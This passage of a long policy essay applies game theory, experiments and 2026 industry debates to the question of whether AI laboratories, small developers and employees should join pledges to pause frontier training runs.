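None of these releases would by itself have broken a promise about training, because a company can finish a run in August and release the model in November without starting another run. It can also train in secret for months and release nothing. Participants therefore need the dates of a rival's runs to know whether it has abstained. But four releases in seven weeks suggest that Google felt strong pressure to keep up, which should lower the estimated likelihood that it would accept a long pause.

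In 2026, laboratories stopped when something frightened them and started again when they thought they had fixed it. Similar incidents can make several laboratories pause at about the same time, so j is probably much higher in the month after a serious accident than a year later. There is little evidence so far that one laboratory's pause caused a rival to give up a run it would otherwise have started. Anthropic's November delay could still do so, since Amodei announced it only days ago.

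Chinese laboratories are harder to predict. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Trump also rejected a slowdown. An American laboratory can still forgo large training runs without his support, but a pledge that needs Chinese members has to overcome both governments' objections.

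### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

Case histories can't show what would have happened under different terms. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested different terms with 400 students in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put the students into groups of ten and gave each one 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips were worth 10 cents each if kept, and the other ten were worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten members 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15 from a separate fund.

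Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone could see the pledges, which were not binding.

When the target was known to be 150 chips, a group could reach it if everyone gave 15. Each player's ten cheap chips and five expensive ones cost €6 in total and returned €7.50. A player who held back the expensive chips would save €5 but lose €15 when the group missed its target. Someone who trusted the others therefore had a selfish reason to keep the pledge, which made this an assurance game. Eight of the ten groups reached the target. Making the size of the loss uncertain did little to reduce cooperation.

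In another version the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and the players learnt it only after contributing. Within that range, each extra chip cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point:

gain to the giver = 0.01 × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20

Giving an expensive chip cost a player €1, which was now more than that player gained from it. But the ten players together gained €2 from each chip, so they would all have done better if they had all given. The uncertainty had turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Players proposed ambitious totals, pledged somewhat less and then gave much less than they had pledged. The average group gave fewer than 100 chips, too few to reach even the lowest possible target.

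By the same arithmetic, giving an expensive chip would pay only if the range of possible targets were narrower than about 16 chips. In a 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found a sharp change of this kind. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost always failed to when it was wide. In 2016 they added a stage in which players reviewed one another's pledges. The reviews led players to promise more but had little effect on what they gave.

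Laboratories' situation is much closer to the uncertain version. Nobody knows which model will be the first that its developer can't control, or how many laboratories must abstain to prevent it. A precise limit in the pledge doesn't remove that uncertainty. If members agree not to train above 10^27 FLOP, everyone knows what counts as a breach, but a member can still think that one run slightly above the limit would probably do no harm.

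The players were strangers risking a few euros, and they couldn't punish anyone who broke a pledge. Laboratories deal with one another for years and can resume large training runs if a rival cheats. This should make them more likely to keep a pledge, provided they can detect cheating, but they also have far more to gain by breaking one. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how uncertainty changes cooperation than to the percentage of laboratories that would keep a pledge.

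### What should raise or lower the estimate

| Feature | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the pledge | Most of the laboratories it would restrict | Outsiders, or only the current leader |
| What abstaining costs | A few weeks' delay | Enough time for a rival outside the pledge to overtake |
| Whether others can see a breach | Evaluators read the job logs and publish within days | Members report on themselves, perhaps weeks later |
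| Who can change the terms | Members acting together | Each member alone |
| What members fear | A recent accident that could have happened to any of them | A danger that may begin at an unknown level |
| What outsiders do | Funders, customers or governments penalise a breach | Governments urge the laboratories to race |

How much members must give up and how easily others can check that they comply probably deserve the most weight. These two factors best explain why biologists kept promises with no formal penalty while AI companies did poorly on promises that demanded a lot or were hard to check. But a pledge can demand little because it doesn't restrict its members, so the participant should estimate the chance that the others will hold back enough to slow frontier AI development, which may be much lower than the chance that they will sign.

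Suppose the leading developer is considering a pledge that works only if its four main rivals also abstain. The probabilities below are rough judgements, which a participant should replace with its own. For a six-week stop checked by embedded evaluators, the developer might put j at 0.5 and k at 0.9, so each rival abstains with probability 0.45. If the rivals decide independently, all four abstain about 4 per cent of the time. Just after an accident that has alarmed the whole industry, j might be 0.8, which raises the chance that all four abstain to about 27 per cent. For a six-month stop with no outside checks, j might be 0.1 and k 0.6, which lowers that chance to about one in 77,000.

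The last figure is too precise to take literally, because rivals influence one another and share the same fears. But even if the true chance were a thousand times higher, it would be only a little over 1 per cent. The developer would do better to seek a shorter stop, better checks or a pledge that can work with fewer members than to refine the estimate.

The small developer can use the same method to predict whether the pledge will succeed without it. An employee has to estimate instead how many colleagues would refuse work or resign. In 2018, nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, but only about a dozen were reported to have resigned over it. Google still decided not to renew the contract, so signatures can influence management even when few people leave. An employee whose plan depends on hundreds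 of resignations should count only colleagues who have said they would resign, and expect some of them to stay.

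## Choosing between an unconditional, a conditional and a trial commitment

A laboratory that pledges unconditionally may be the only one to stop. A conditional pledge rules that out but may never take effect. A trial pause limits the loss to a few weeks or months. The best choice depends largely on what the other laboratories would do if they were sure everyone else was abstaining.

### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

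Suppose two developers must each decide whether to start a large training run. Each number is the value of an outcome to one developer, counting both profit and safety. The other developer has the same preferences.

| This developer's choice | The other abstains | The other trains |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 4 | 0 |
| Train | 3 | 2 |

If the other abstains with probability q, then:

value of abstaining = 4q

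value of training = 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Abstaining is better when q is above two thirds. At q = 0.8, abstaining is worth 3.2 and training is worth 2.8, while at q = 0.5, abstaining is worth 2 and training is worth 2.5. This is an assurance game, so good evidence about the other developer can be enough to change the decision.

If the value of training alone rises from 3 to 5, training is worth 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q for every possible q. Each developer then does better by training even if it is certain that the other will abstain, although both would prefer the 4 from abstaining together to the 2 from training together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance alone can't solve. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example by penalising a developer that trains.

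The game changes when the value of training alone passes 4, and a modest difference of opinion about risk can move it that far. Suppose a developer values building the next generation of models first, and safely, at 6, and losing control of them at −4. If r is the chance of losing control, training alone is worth 6 − 10r. At a risk of 10 per cent that is 5, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. At 30 per cent it is 3, which makes it an assurance game. Two executives with identical values could therefore disagree about which game they are in. (The calculation holds the other payoffs fixed. A higher risk would also make it worse to be in a world where the rival trains.)

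A laboratory is more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma if it expects the winner to take most of the market, thinks its own models are safe, or expects to escape most of the damage from an accident. It is more likely to be in an assurance game if it thinks anyone's next model could harm everyone, including its developer, and that being first brings only a temporary advantage.

Demis Hassabis has described the preferences of an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. According to the transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*, he answered "I think so" and added that the coordination would be hard. His answer shows only his own preference, and Google might act differently. Sébastien Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, later used a meme to mock the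 idea of a coordinated slowdown, which left Shapira unsure whether Hassabis had been speaking for the company. Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive to work on governance, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*.

It is harder to tell whether a conditional pledge would appeal to Amodei. He calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, and his reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first. Only the second reason would disappear if those states stopped too. If he thinks the benefits are worth more than the extra safety, he would rather everyone trained than everyone abstained, and even certainty that rivals would abstain wouldn't persuade him to join.

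In both games, a laboratory that expects the others to train has no reason to stop first, so watching what laboratories do now can't show which game they are in. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) makes this point about companies that all agree a slowdown would make AI safer but fear losing customers, investors and researchers while they wait. OpenAI added a similar concern to its safety framework in 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A participant would learn more by asking each rival what it would do if all the others had verifiably stopped.

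### How one holdout can spoil a pledge

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a circular island where each citizen builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody, however high the other walls are. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good.

Delaying the frontier is similar because the fastest developer sets the date. Let g be how many months behind the leader a developer would reach the next capability, and T how many months of progress it gives up. Then:

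delay to the frontier = the smallest value of g + T among all developers

Suppose the leading developer's two American rivals are three and four months behind, and the best Chinese laboratory is seven months behind. The table shows the effect of the leader stopping for six months if nobody else slows down.

| Who stops for six months | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| The leader | 3 months |
| The leader and the rival four months behind | 3 months |
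| The leader and the rival three months behind | 4 months |
| The leader and both American rivals | 6 months |

The second American rival adds no delay by joining unless the nearest one also joins. A partial pledge can therefore work if it includes every company near the frontier. In this example, the three American companies could delay the frontier by up to seven months without any Chinese member, but stopping for longer would add no further delay unless Chinese laboratories relied on copying American models.

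A pledge that only some laboratories join can also reduce danger without slowing progress at the frontier. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 2 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 9.6 per cent. If one laboratory stops, it falls to 7.8 per cent, even if the other four advance as quickly as before. Abstention is therefore more like Hirshleifer's sea wall when a participant mainly wants to give society more time than when it mainly wants to prevent accidents of its own.

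People often fail to provide weakest-link goods even when nobody gains by holding out. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked groups of 14 to 16 people to choose numbers from 1 to 7. Each person earned more the higher the group's lowest number was, but less the higher their own number was. They each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. The lowest choice in these groups dropped to 1 within a few rounds, while most pairs who kept playing together reached 7.

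A pledge among the four or five leading laboratories is closer to the pairs of players than a pledge that needs every AI company in the world would be. But unlike the players, laboratories can talk to each other.

### Models of AI races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the first formal models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

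When all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount D, the leader can be only so careful before its nearest rival finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake:

leader's safety level = D / e (or 1, if D is larger than e)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader takes every precaution. So a pledge could make the race safer even without delaying anyone, if it made laboratories less afraid of losing to each other.

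Armstrong and his colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is only slightly behind has a reason to take risks. This is a weak argument for letting auditors report whether a laboratory has kept its promise without revealing how capable its AI models are. The argument is weak because teams in their model of the race cannot stop and wait or make agreements.

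The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts (2020) modelled races with many rounds in *To Regulate or Not*. Developers choose between a safe method and a faster unsafe one, meet different opponents, and tend to copy whichever developers do best. An unsafe developer may lose everything it has gained. When the prize for winning is large and the race short, the authors found a middle range of risk in which society would prefer everyone to be safe but the unsafe method spreads. Let v be the speed of the unsafe method relative to the safe one. The range is:

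1 − 1/v < chance of losing everything < 1 − 1/(3v)

If the unsafe method is 1.5 times as fast, developers' interests conflict with everyone else's when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, speed is better for everyone on the model's assumptions, and above it, developers choose safety for their own sake. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67 per cent and an assurance game from there to 78. But the model assumes that a developer's carelessness hurts only that developer. If others would share in the disaster, society would prefer safety at risks much lower than 33 per cent, and the range would be wider.

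*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), by the same four researchers, models developers who can make binding agreements to act safely, and penalizes only those who break them. These agreements produced good outcomes for society in every short race considered, whereas punishing all risk-taking sometimes suppressed useful innovation. This is encouraging for voluntary pledges, but the result depends on penalties that most AI pledges lack. The modeled developers also meet in many separate races, so one holdout can't spoil an agreement for everyone, whereas at the frontier it can.

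Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply similar reasoning to states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power. Katzke and Futerman reply that if so, a rival about to lose might start a war, and the winner might lose control of its own system or of its own government. They conclude that the United States and its rival face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Their argument depends on both governments believing in these dangers as firmly as in the power, because a government that believes only in the power is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

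### Conditional pledges as assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute only if enough other people make the same promise. Crowdfunding sites use assurance contracts when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. A conditional pledge to forgo large training runs can work the same way.

Suppose the payoffs are as above, and the contract requires both developers to stop if both sign but binds neither otherwise. A developer that signs gets 4 if the other signs and 2 if it doesn't. A developer that refuses gets 2 either way, provided the other trains once the contract fails. A developer therefore can't lose by signing and gains 2 if the other signs, so it no longer needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will stop.

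The same is true when training alone pays 5, since neither developer can get that 5 by refusing to sign. The temptation returns once the contract takes effect, when a member can gain 1 by secretly training. To remove it:

chance of detection × penalty > 1

If auditors would catch a breach half the time, the penalty has to exceed 2, the whole gain from the agreement. In an assurance game, a member gains nothing by cheating on a rival that keeps its word, so members mainly need evidence that the others have stopped.

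Free riding can return when there are more than two laboratories. If the contract takes effect once eight of ten have signed, a laboratory that expects eight others to sign would rather stay out. Organisers can avoid this by requiring every laboratory near the frontier to join, but then any of them can block the agreement. Estimating the chance that its own signature will decide whether the contract takes effect helps a participant judge which problem is more serious.

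The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how to write the condition. It could take effect only once it had been ratified by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. If the treaty had required only eleven ratifications, countries that used very little could have brought it into force. An AI pledge could similarly take effect only once its members together owned, say, 80 per cent of the chips capable of frontier training. The small developer could then sign without anyone mistaking its signature for progress in restraining frontier training.

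Signing still takes lawyers, audits and executives' time, so a laboratory may not bother if it thinks the contract will fail. *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) proposes paying the signatories if too few people sign. Suppose signing costs 0.1 and the other developer has a 2 per cent chance of signing. The expected gain is 0.04, which is less than the cost of signing. If a foundation promises 0.1 to anyone who signs a contract that fails, the expected gain rises to about 0.14, which is more than the cost. The foundation would have to cover only the cost of signing, which is far less than the cost of stopping.

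Employees could also use an assurance contract. If management would cancel a training run when 800 researchers refused to work on it, each researcher could sign a refusal that a lawyer would keep secret until 800 had signed. If only 100 signed, they would risk little as long as the lawyer kept their names secret. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic describe such arrangements in *Information Escrows* (2012).

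### Conditions that may never be met

A conditional pledge doesn't restrict a laboratory until the condition is met, so a laboratory can also sign one that it never expects to have to keep. The more developers the condition requires, the less likely it is to be met. If four named rivals decide independently and each would join with probability 0.7, all four join 24 per cent of the time. If the pledge instead needs 20 developers, all of them join only 12 per cent of the time, even if each would join with probability 0.9.

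In March 2026 the campaign group StopTheRace.ai protested outside the offices of AI companies, asking each company to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* called the request reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mainly raise awareness. It added that Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar in principle, and that Anthropic had expressed interest but had made no explicit commitment in its new scaling policy.

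Anthropic's statement of June 2026, *When AI Builds Itself*, led to headlines saying the company had called for a pause. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, disputed this in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*. He observed that Anthropic wanted the "option" of a pause and pointed to the "least cautious actors" as a reason for continuing in the meantime. He thinks Anthropic will probably never use the option, and called the statement "cost-free" rhetoric well timed for its share sale. Tech Trenches treated the statement as a conditional promise, but dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

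Marcus's reading seems right. Saying that the world should be able to pause is different from saying that Anthropic would favour a pause if everyone joined. A conditional pledge might read: "We will start no pretraining run for twelve months from the day on which OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have signed this promise and embedded evaluators can read all five companies' job logs." Rivals could accept that offer by signing it, but they couldn't accept Anthropic's June statement because it lacked the terms that Hahn found missing.

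His suspicion about Anthropic's motives is harder to confirm. The company has since delayed a training run without waiting for others to do the same, which is some evidence that it will accept a disadvantage. But it didn't propose a joint delay to its rivals, so nobody knows whether it would sign a joint pledge.

Someone could still defend asking for the option to hold back. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, lists "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it, as one of three things that make advanced AI safer to develop. Inspectors, shared definitions and signed conditional pledges all add to that ability before anyone stops. Staff at more than one laboratory have asked for such preparation. In their letter of July 2026, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier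 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. The option has value only if somebody builds those tools, so a participant can judge a laboratory's sincerity partly by how much it spends on them.

### A trial pause over ten periods

A participant that doesn't want to wait for signatures can stop large training runs first and see how others respond. Suppose the two developers play the assurance game ten times, perhaps once every two months. If neither stops first, both train in every round and each gets 2 × 10 = 20.

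One of them now abstains in the first period. It gets 0 instead of 2. If the other follows from the second period onwards, each gets 4 instead of 2 for nine periods, a gain of 18. If the other doesn't follow, the first developer resumes training and has lost only the initial 2. With q as the probability that the other follows:

expected gain = 18q − 2

The trial is worthwhile if q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. An unconditional pledge to abstain for all ten periods also gains 16 overall if the other follows, but it loses 20 if the other doesn't, so q must be above about 56 per cent.

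The low figure of 11 per cent depends on the developer returning to its old position after a failed trial. If it has permanently lost customers or staff, it might get 1 instead of 2 in each of the nine remaining periods. It might also get less than 4 after a successful trial if its rival used the first period to catch up.

| Commitment | Total if the other follows | Total if it doesn't | Chance of following needed |
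|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, lost ground recovered | 36 | 18 | 11% |
| Trial, permanent loss only if the other trains on | 36 | 9 | 41% |
| Trial, permanent loss either way | 27 | 9 | 61% |
| Unconditional for ten periods | 36 | 0 | 56% |

A trial pause is a serious risk for a developer unless it can recover from the delay. The leading developer can probably recover from a six-week pause, since it would still be ahead when it resumed. Even if it lost first place, it might lose less influence over safety than it fears. thezvi notes that even Amodei admits a company can spread good practices from second place.

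Rivals also need time to respond. If the other developer takes three periods to check that the pause is real and persuade its board, the first loses 6 at the start and can gain only 14 afterwards, so q must be above 43 per cent. A laboratory can reduce this problem by announcing a trial months ahead and letting evaluators in before it starts, so that rivals can do most of their checking while the laboratory is still training.

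A trial can work even when training alone is worth 5. If the first developer will resume training as soon as it sees the other train, the other gets 5 only once. After that, it chooses between 4 a period for joining the pause and 2 for continuing to train. The threat of resuming acts as a penalty, but it weakens near a known end date. A member that cheats in the last period has nothing more to lose, and others who expect this may cheat earlier. Members could avoid a known end date by renewing the pause repeatedly without deciding in advance when to stop.

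None of this makes q large. A commenter in the discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* called an announced pause by Anthropic alone a "one-time-only irreversible move" with very little chance of leading to a global one. Another replied by asking what the alternative was, and doubted that Anthropic would solve alignment in time by continuing. Announcing an end date largely answers the objection that the move is irreversible, but not the doubt that anyone would follow. A commenter in the older thread *ai pause will likely backfire* made the related objection that supporters can't assume a stop-gap will lead to a global pause just because they intend it to. They must say whether it would still be better than nothing if it didn't. For a short trial, that depends on whether the laboratory can use those weeks well on its own.

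### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, supports a pause that everyone joins. In March 2026, his post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* parodied an exchange in which a supporter keeps proposing a verifiable agreement with China and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. After readers complained that this was unfair, he replied in *Open Thread 427* that there were good objections to a pause but the public debate had mostly failed to reach them.

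In the autumn Alexander criticised people who do want unilateral pauses. The "SURA" in his essay *Against SURA* stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In the definition thezvi quotes, SURA supporters believe that companies worried about alignment must stop, their worried employees must quit whatever their role, and worried countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Supporters believe this holds even for those who expect everyone else to keep racing, and Alexander says the supporters have no plan for what happens then.

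He compares Plan A, which is to work for a global pause, with Plan C, which covers what to do without one. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps. The companies that care most about alignment race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves. They then concentrate on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

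Alexander prefers Plan A but doubts it will happen, so he thinks much of the chance of a good outcome comes from Plan C. If the careful companies stop and their careful employees leave, Plan C loses the people and the lead it needs. He would therefore campaign for a global pause without sacrificing Plan C.

The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the chance of a good outcome is 95 per cent with a pause and 75 per cent without one. If unilateral stops raise the chance of a pause to 13 per cent, they are worthwhile only if they lower the chance of a good outcome without a pause by less than about 0.7 percentage points. If that chance is only 20 per cent to begin with, the limit rises to about 2.6 points, so people who distrust Plan C should accept nearly four times as much damage to it.

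Alexander is fairly optimistic. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, he puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent and gives a very good version of Plan C at least a 90 per cent chance. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone with a lead of 6 to 12 months to solve alignment alone.

thezvi accepts that Plan C supplies much of the hope. He also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if every careful company and employee followed it. But no single decision has that effect, and he expects reasonable versions, such as some employees leaving and explaining why, to help both plans. That is a fair criticism of applying Alexander's argument to one participant. An employee whose departure barely affects the company's lead barely affects Plan C either.

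Vitalik objects that Plan C differs from an openly domineering strategy only in tone, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side accelerate before the bad side can catch up. Plan C has a strategic problem as well as this moral one. Suppose each of two laboratories thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its models and the other has a 40 per cent chance. Using the earlier formula, each values training alone at 5.5, so both are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Plan C works as intended only if the less careful companies don't believe they are the careful ones.

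It also relies on the companies agreeing to a joint pause quickly, just as the next step had become most valuable, and verifying compliance with methods they might never have used. Alexander can reply that the danger would be obvious by then, which would make agreement easier. Even if he is right, practising earlier would help, and a short trial pause would be one way to do that.

### Irving's limited pause

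Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause, and says Alexander admits this deep in his own essay. In the version Irving defends, a frontier laboratory announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to stop, the laboratory resumes training.

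The laboratory would define the pause itself. Irving thinks this makes a unilateral pause much easier to arrange than a coordinated one, since the laboratory can fit the terms to its existing teams and disrupt less of its other work. It could then adapt and strengthen the definition with other companies and countries. But rivals may not know what they have to match. If Anthropic stopped "frontier pretraining" as it defines the term and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, each could reasonably say that the other hadn't matched its pause.

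Much of Alexander's criticism doesn't apply to this plan, because it covers what happens if the race continues and keeps careful staff at the company. But it still uses up part of the lead that Plan C needs. If the leading developer lost six full weeks of progress, it would give up half of its three-month lead. By Lifland's estimate, stopping only pretraining would set the developer back far less, but would also do very little to delay dangerous capabilities directly. A participant who accepts that estimate should judge a short pretraining pause mainly by whether it would lead others to join a longer one.

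Irving also disputes the game-theoretic argument that a conditional pledge should be easier to obtain than an unconditional one, since any company willing to stop regardless should also be willing to stop if others do. He replies that a conditional pledge requires a company to act, or promise to act, on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies don't usually do.

Suppose Google signs a pledge to stop large training runs once its main rivals have stopped, and in February Anthropic says it has stopped. A week later, Anthropic releases a model that it may have finished training in December. Google's executives have to decide whether the condition has been met before they cancel a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It would be much easier for them to decide to stop if Google's own agents had broken into another company.

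The record of 2026 fits his claim, since laboratories paused alone but not by agreement. They were fixing their own problems, though, so their pauses are weak evidence that a company would stop to influence its rivals. Irving's plan can also face ambiguous evidence, because the laboratory would have to decide before its pause ended whether others had followed. The main difference is that when the laboratory can't tell, it carries on training under a conditional pledge, whereas in a trial pause it has at least already stopped.

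A precise announcement would make that decision easier. A laboratory could say: "From 1 February to 29 March 2027 we will do no pretraining. If three of these four companies have stopped pretraining by 15 March, as confirmed by evaluators with access to their job logs, we will extend the pause by eight weeks. Otherwise we will resume." This combines a trial with an assurance contract, and a rival that wants a longer pause knows what to do.

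### Pausing first and negotiating

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project on 1 December, goes further and proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal to slow down. The United States would resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. It would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

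Like Irving's pause, this plan begins before anyone else has agreed and allows work to resume. But it covers research as well as training runs, and it ends when negotiations fail rather than on a fixed date. It is mainly meant for a country. A company could stop its own research, but it couldn't negotiate the deal, and its American rivals would continue unless the government stopped them.

Timing seems to be the plan's weakest point. The first strategic arms talks between the Americans and Soviets took two and a half years, from November 1969 to the signing of agreements in May 1972. If Chinese laboratories kept up their speed, a complete American halt would use up the American lead long before talks of that length ended, though the laboratories' reliance on fast-following makes the problem less severe. The plan would be safer with a review date well before the lead ran out, so that the United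 States had to decide whether the talks were progressing while it was still ahead and could resume training.

Lifland accepts these risks because he thinks the safety work will take many years. On his reading, Amodei believes that the right choices, mostly within the United States, can make the danger very small, perhaps after a year or two of extra work. If Amodei is right, American companies could get most of the time they need by using up their lead, and an agreement with China would be useful but not essential. If Lifland is right, no American lead is long enough, and a pause would give far too little time unless it became international. Alexander's Plan C relies on an even more optimistic estimate than Amodei's, since the careful companies would have to finish the work within their lead.

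A participant that is unsure how long the work will take has a good reason to prefer a short trial that could be extended. The participant risks only weeks, and can then either enter a longer agreement or return to the frontier.

### Competition law

Laboratories that agree to stop training may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. The Tribune says the same rules might obstruct Amodei's proposals. Amodei, who has asked for antitrust waivers, calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

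Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. European law specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, laboratories would be holding back a technology they considered dangerous, but a court might still ask why private companies should make that decision for their customers.

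An unconditional pledge that a company makes independently carries the least legal risk, because it involves no agreement. A conditional pledge that rivals accept looks much more like a contract between competitors. A trial pause falls between the two. The company decides to stop on its own, but the pause could be seen as an invitation to collude, and the Federal Trade Commission has acted against such invitations. In 2010 it settled with the rental company U-Haul over invitations to a rival to raise prices, including remarks on a call with investors.

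A company can reduce the antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, or by having a government body propose the terms. Congress could reduce the risk further with an exemption limited to verified pauses. Until then, it is legally safer for a company to begin a pause on its own, for reasons it can explain without mentioning what its rivals will do.

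## What joining or declining tells others

A company that pauses alone may still influence its rivals, because they can see what it gave up and ask why. A participant with no direct effect on the frontier can matter in the same way:

indirect effect = change in the chance that others abstain × delay to the frontier if they do

Suppose that joining raises by one in a thousand the chance that the leading developer stops for six months. If the leader stopped for that long, the frontier would be delayed by about three months, so the small developer's joining adds about two hours of expected delay. The one in a thousand is a guess, and the true figure could be negative if joining made others suspicious.

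### What others might learn

Joining may change some people's minds about the danger. Governments and the public would learn the most, because they can't see unreleased models. A senator who thinks laboratories warn about AI to advertise it has a reason to reconsider if a laboratory cancels a run it had already described to investors.

Rivals and recruits learn more about the company's intentions. Rivals want to know whether it would keep a joint pledge, and recruits want to know whether it would keep its safety promises through a bad quarter.

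Joining can also change estimates of how many others are willing. In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a developer should abstain only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose two chief executives both want to stop, but each thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the other does. Both will train. If they publicly sign a pledge and both estimates rise to 80 per cent, both do better by abstaining. Employees deciding whether to refuse work also need to know how many of their colleagues are willing to refuse, and ministers may want to know how much of the industry is willing to stop before they propose a law.

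### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify productive workers before hiring them. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they get the education. The others would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get it. Employers can then rely on education as a signal even if it teaches nothing useful.

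A developer that takes safety seriously should find abstaining less costly than one that doesn't, because it values the time it gains. Let s be the chance, before the decision, that a developer is serious. If serious developers join with probability a and others with probability b, then:

chance that a developer is serious, given that it joined = (s × a) / [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

The table assumes that s is 50 per cent.

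| Pledge | Serious developers join | Others join | Chance of being serious after joining | Chance of being serious after declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to join | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Costly | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| So costly that most serious developers decline | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

When joining requires no sacrifice, a developer gains three points of credibility by signing but loses 17 by declining. This may be why companies sign so many undemanding pledges. When a pledge is extremely demanding, observers learn a lot from a signature but little from a refusal, since most serious developers refuse too. A developer that declines can publish a counter-offer, such as a lower limit for a shorter time, which helps observers tell whether it objects to the terms or isn't interested.

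A costly signal is convincing only if the cost deters developers that don't care about safety more than it deters those that do. A six-week pause might cost a laboratory millions of dollars and still be a poor signal if the laboratory is rich and expects the publicity to repay it.

The audience's starting opinion matters too. Someone who thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that a developer is serious should raise that to about 32 per cent after seeing it join the costly pledge. Joining can therefore nearly convince a neutral observer but leave a hostile one unconvinced, even if both reason well.

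### The small developer and the employee

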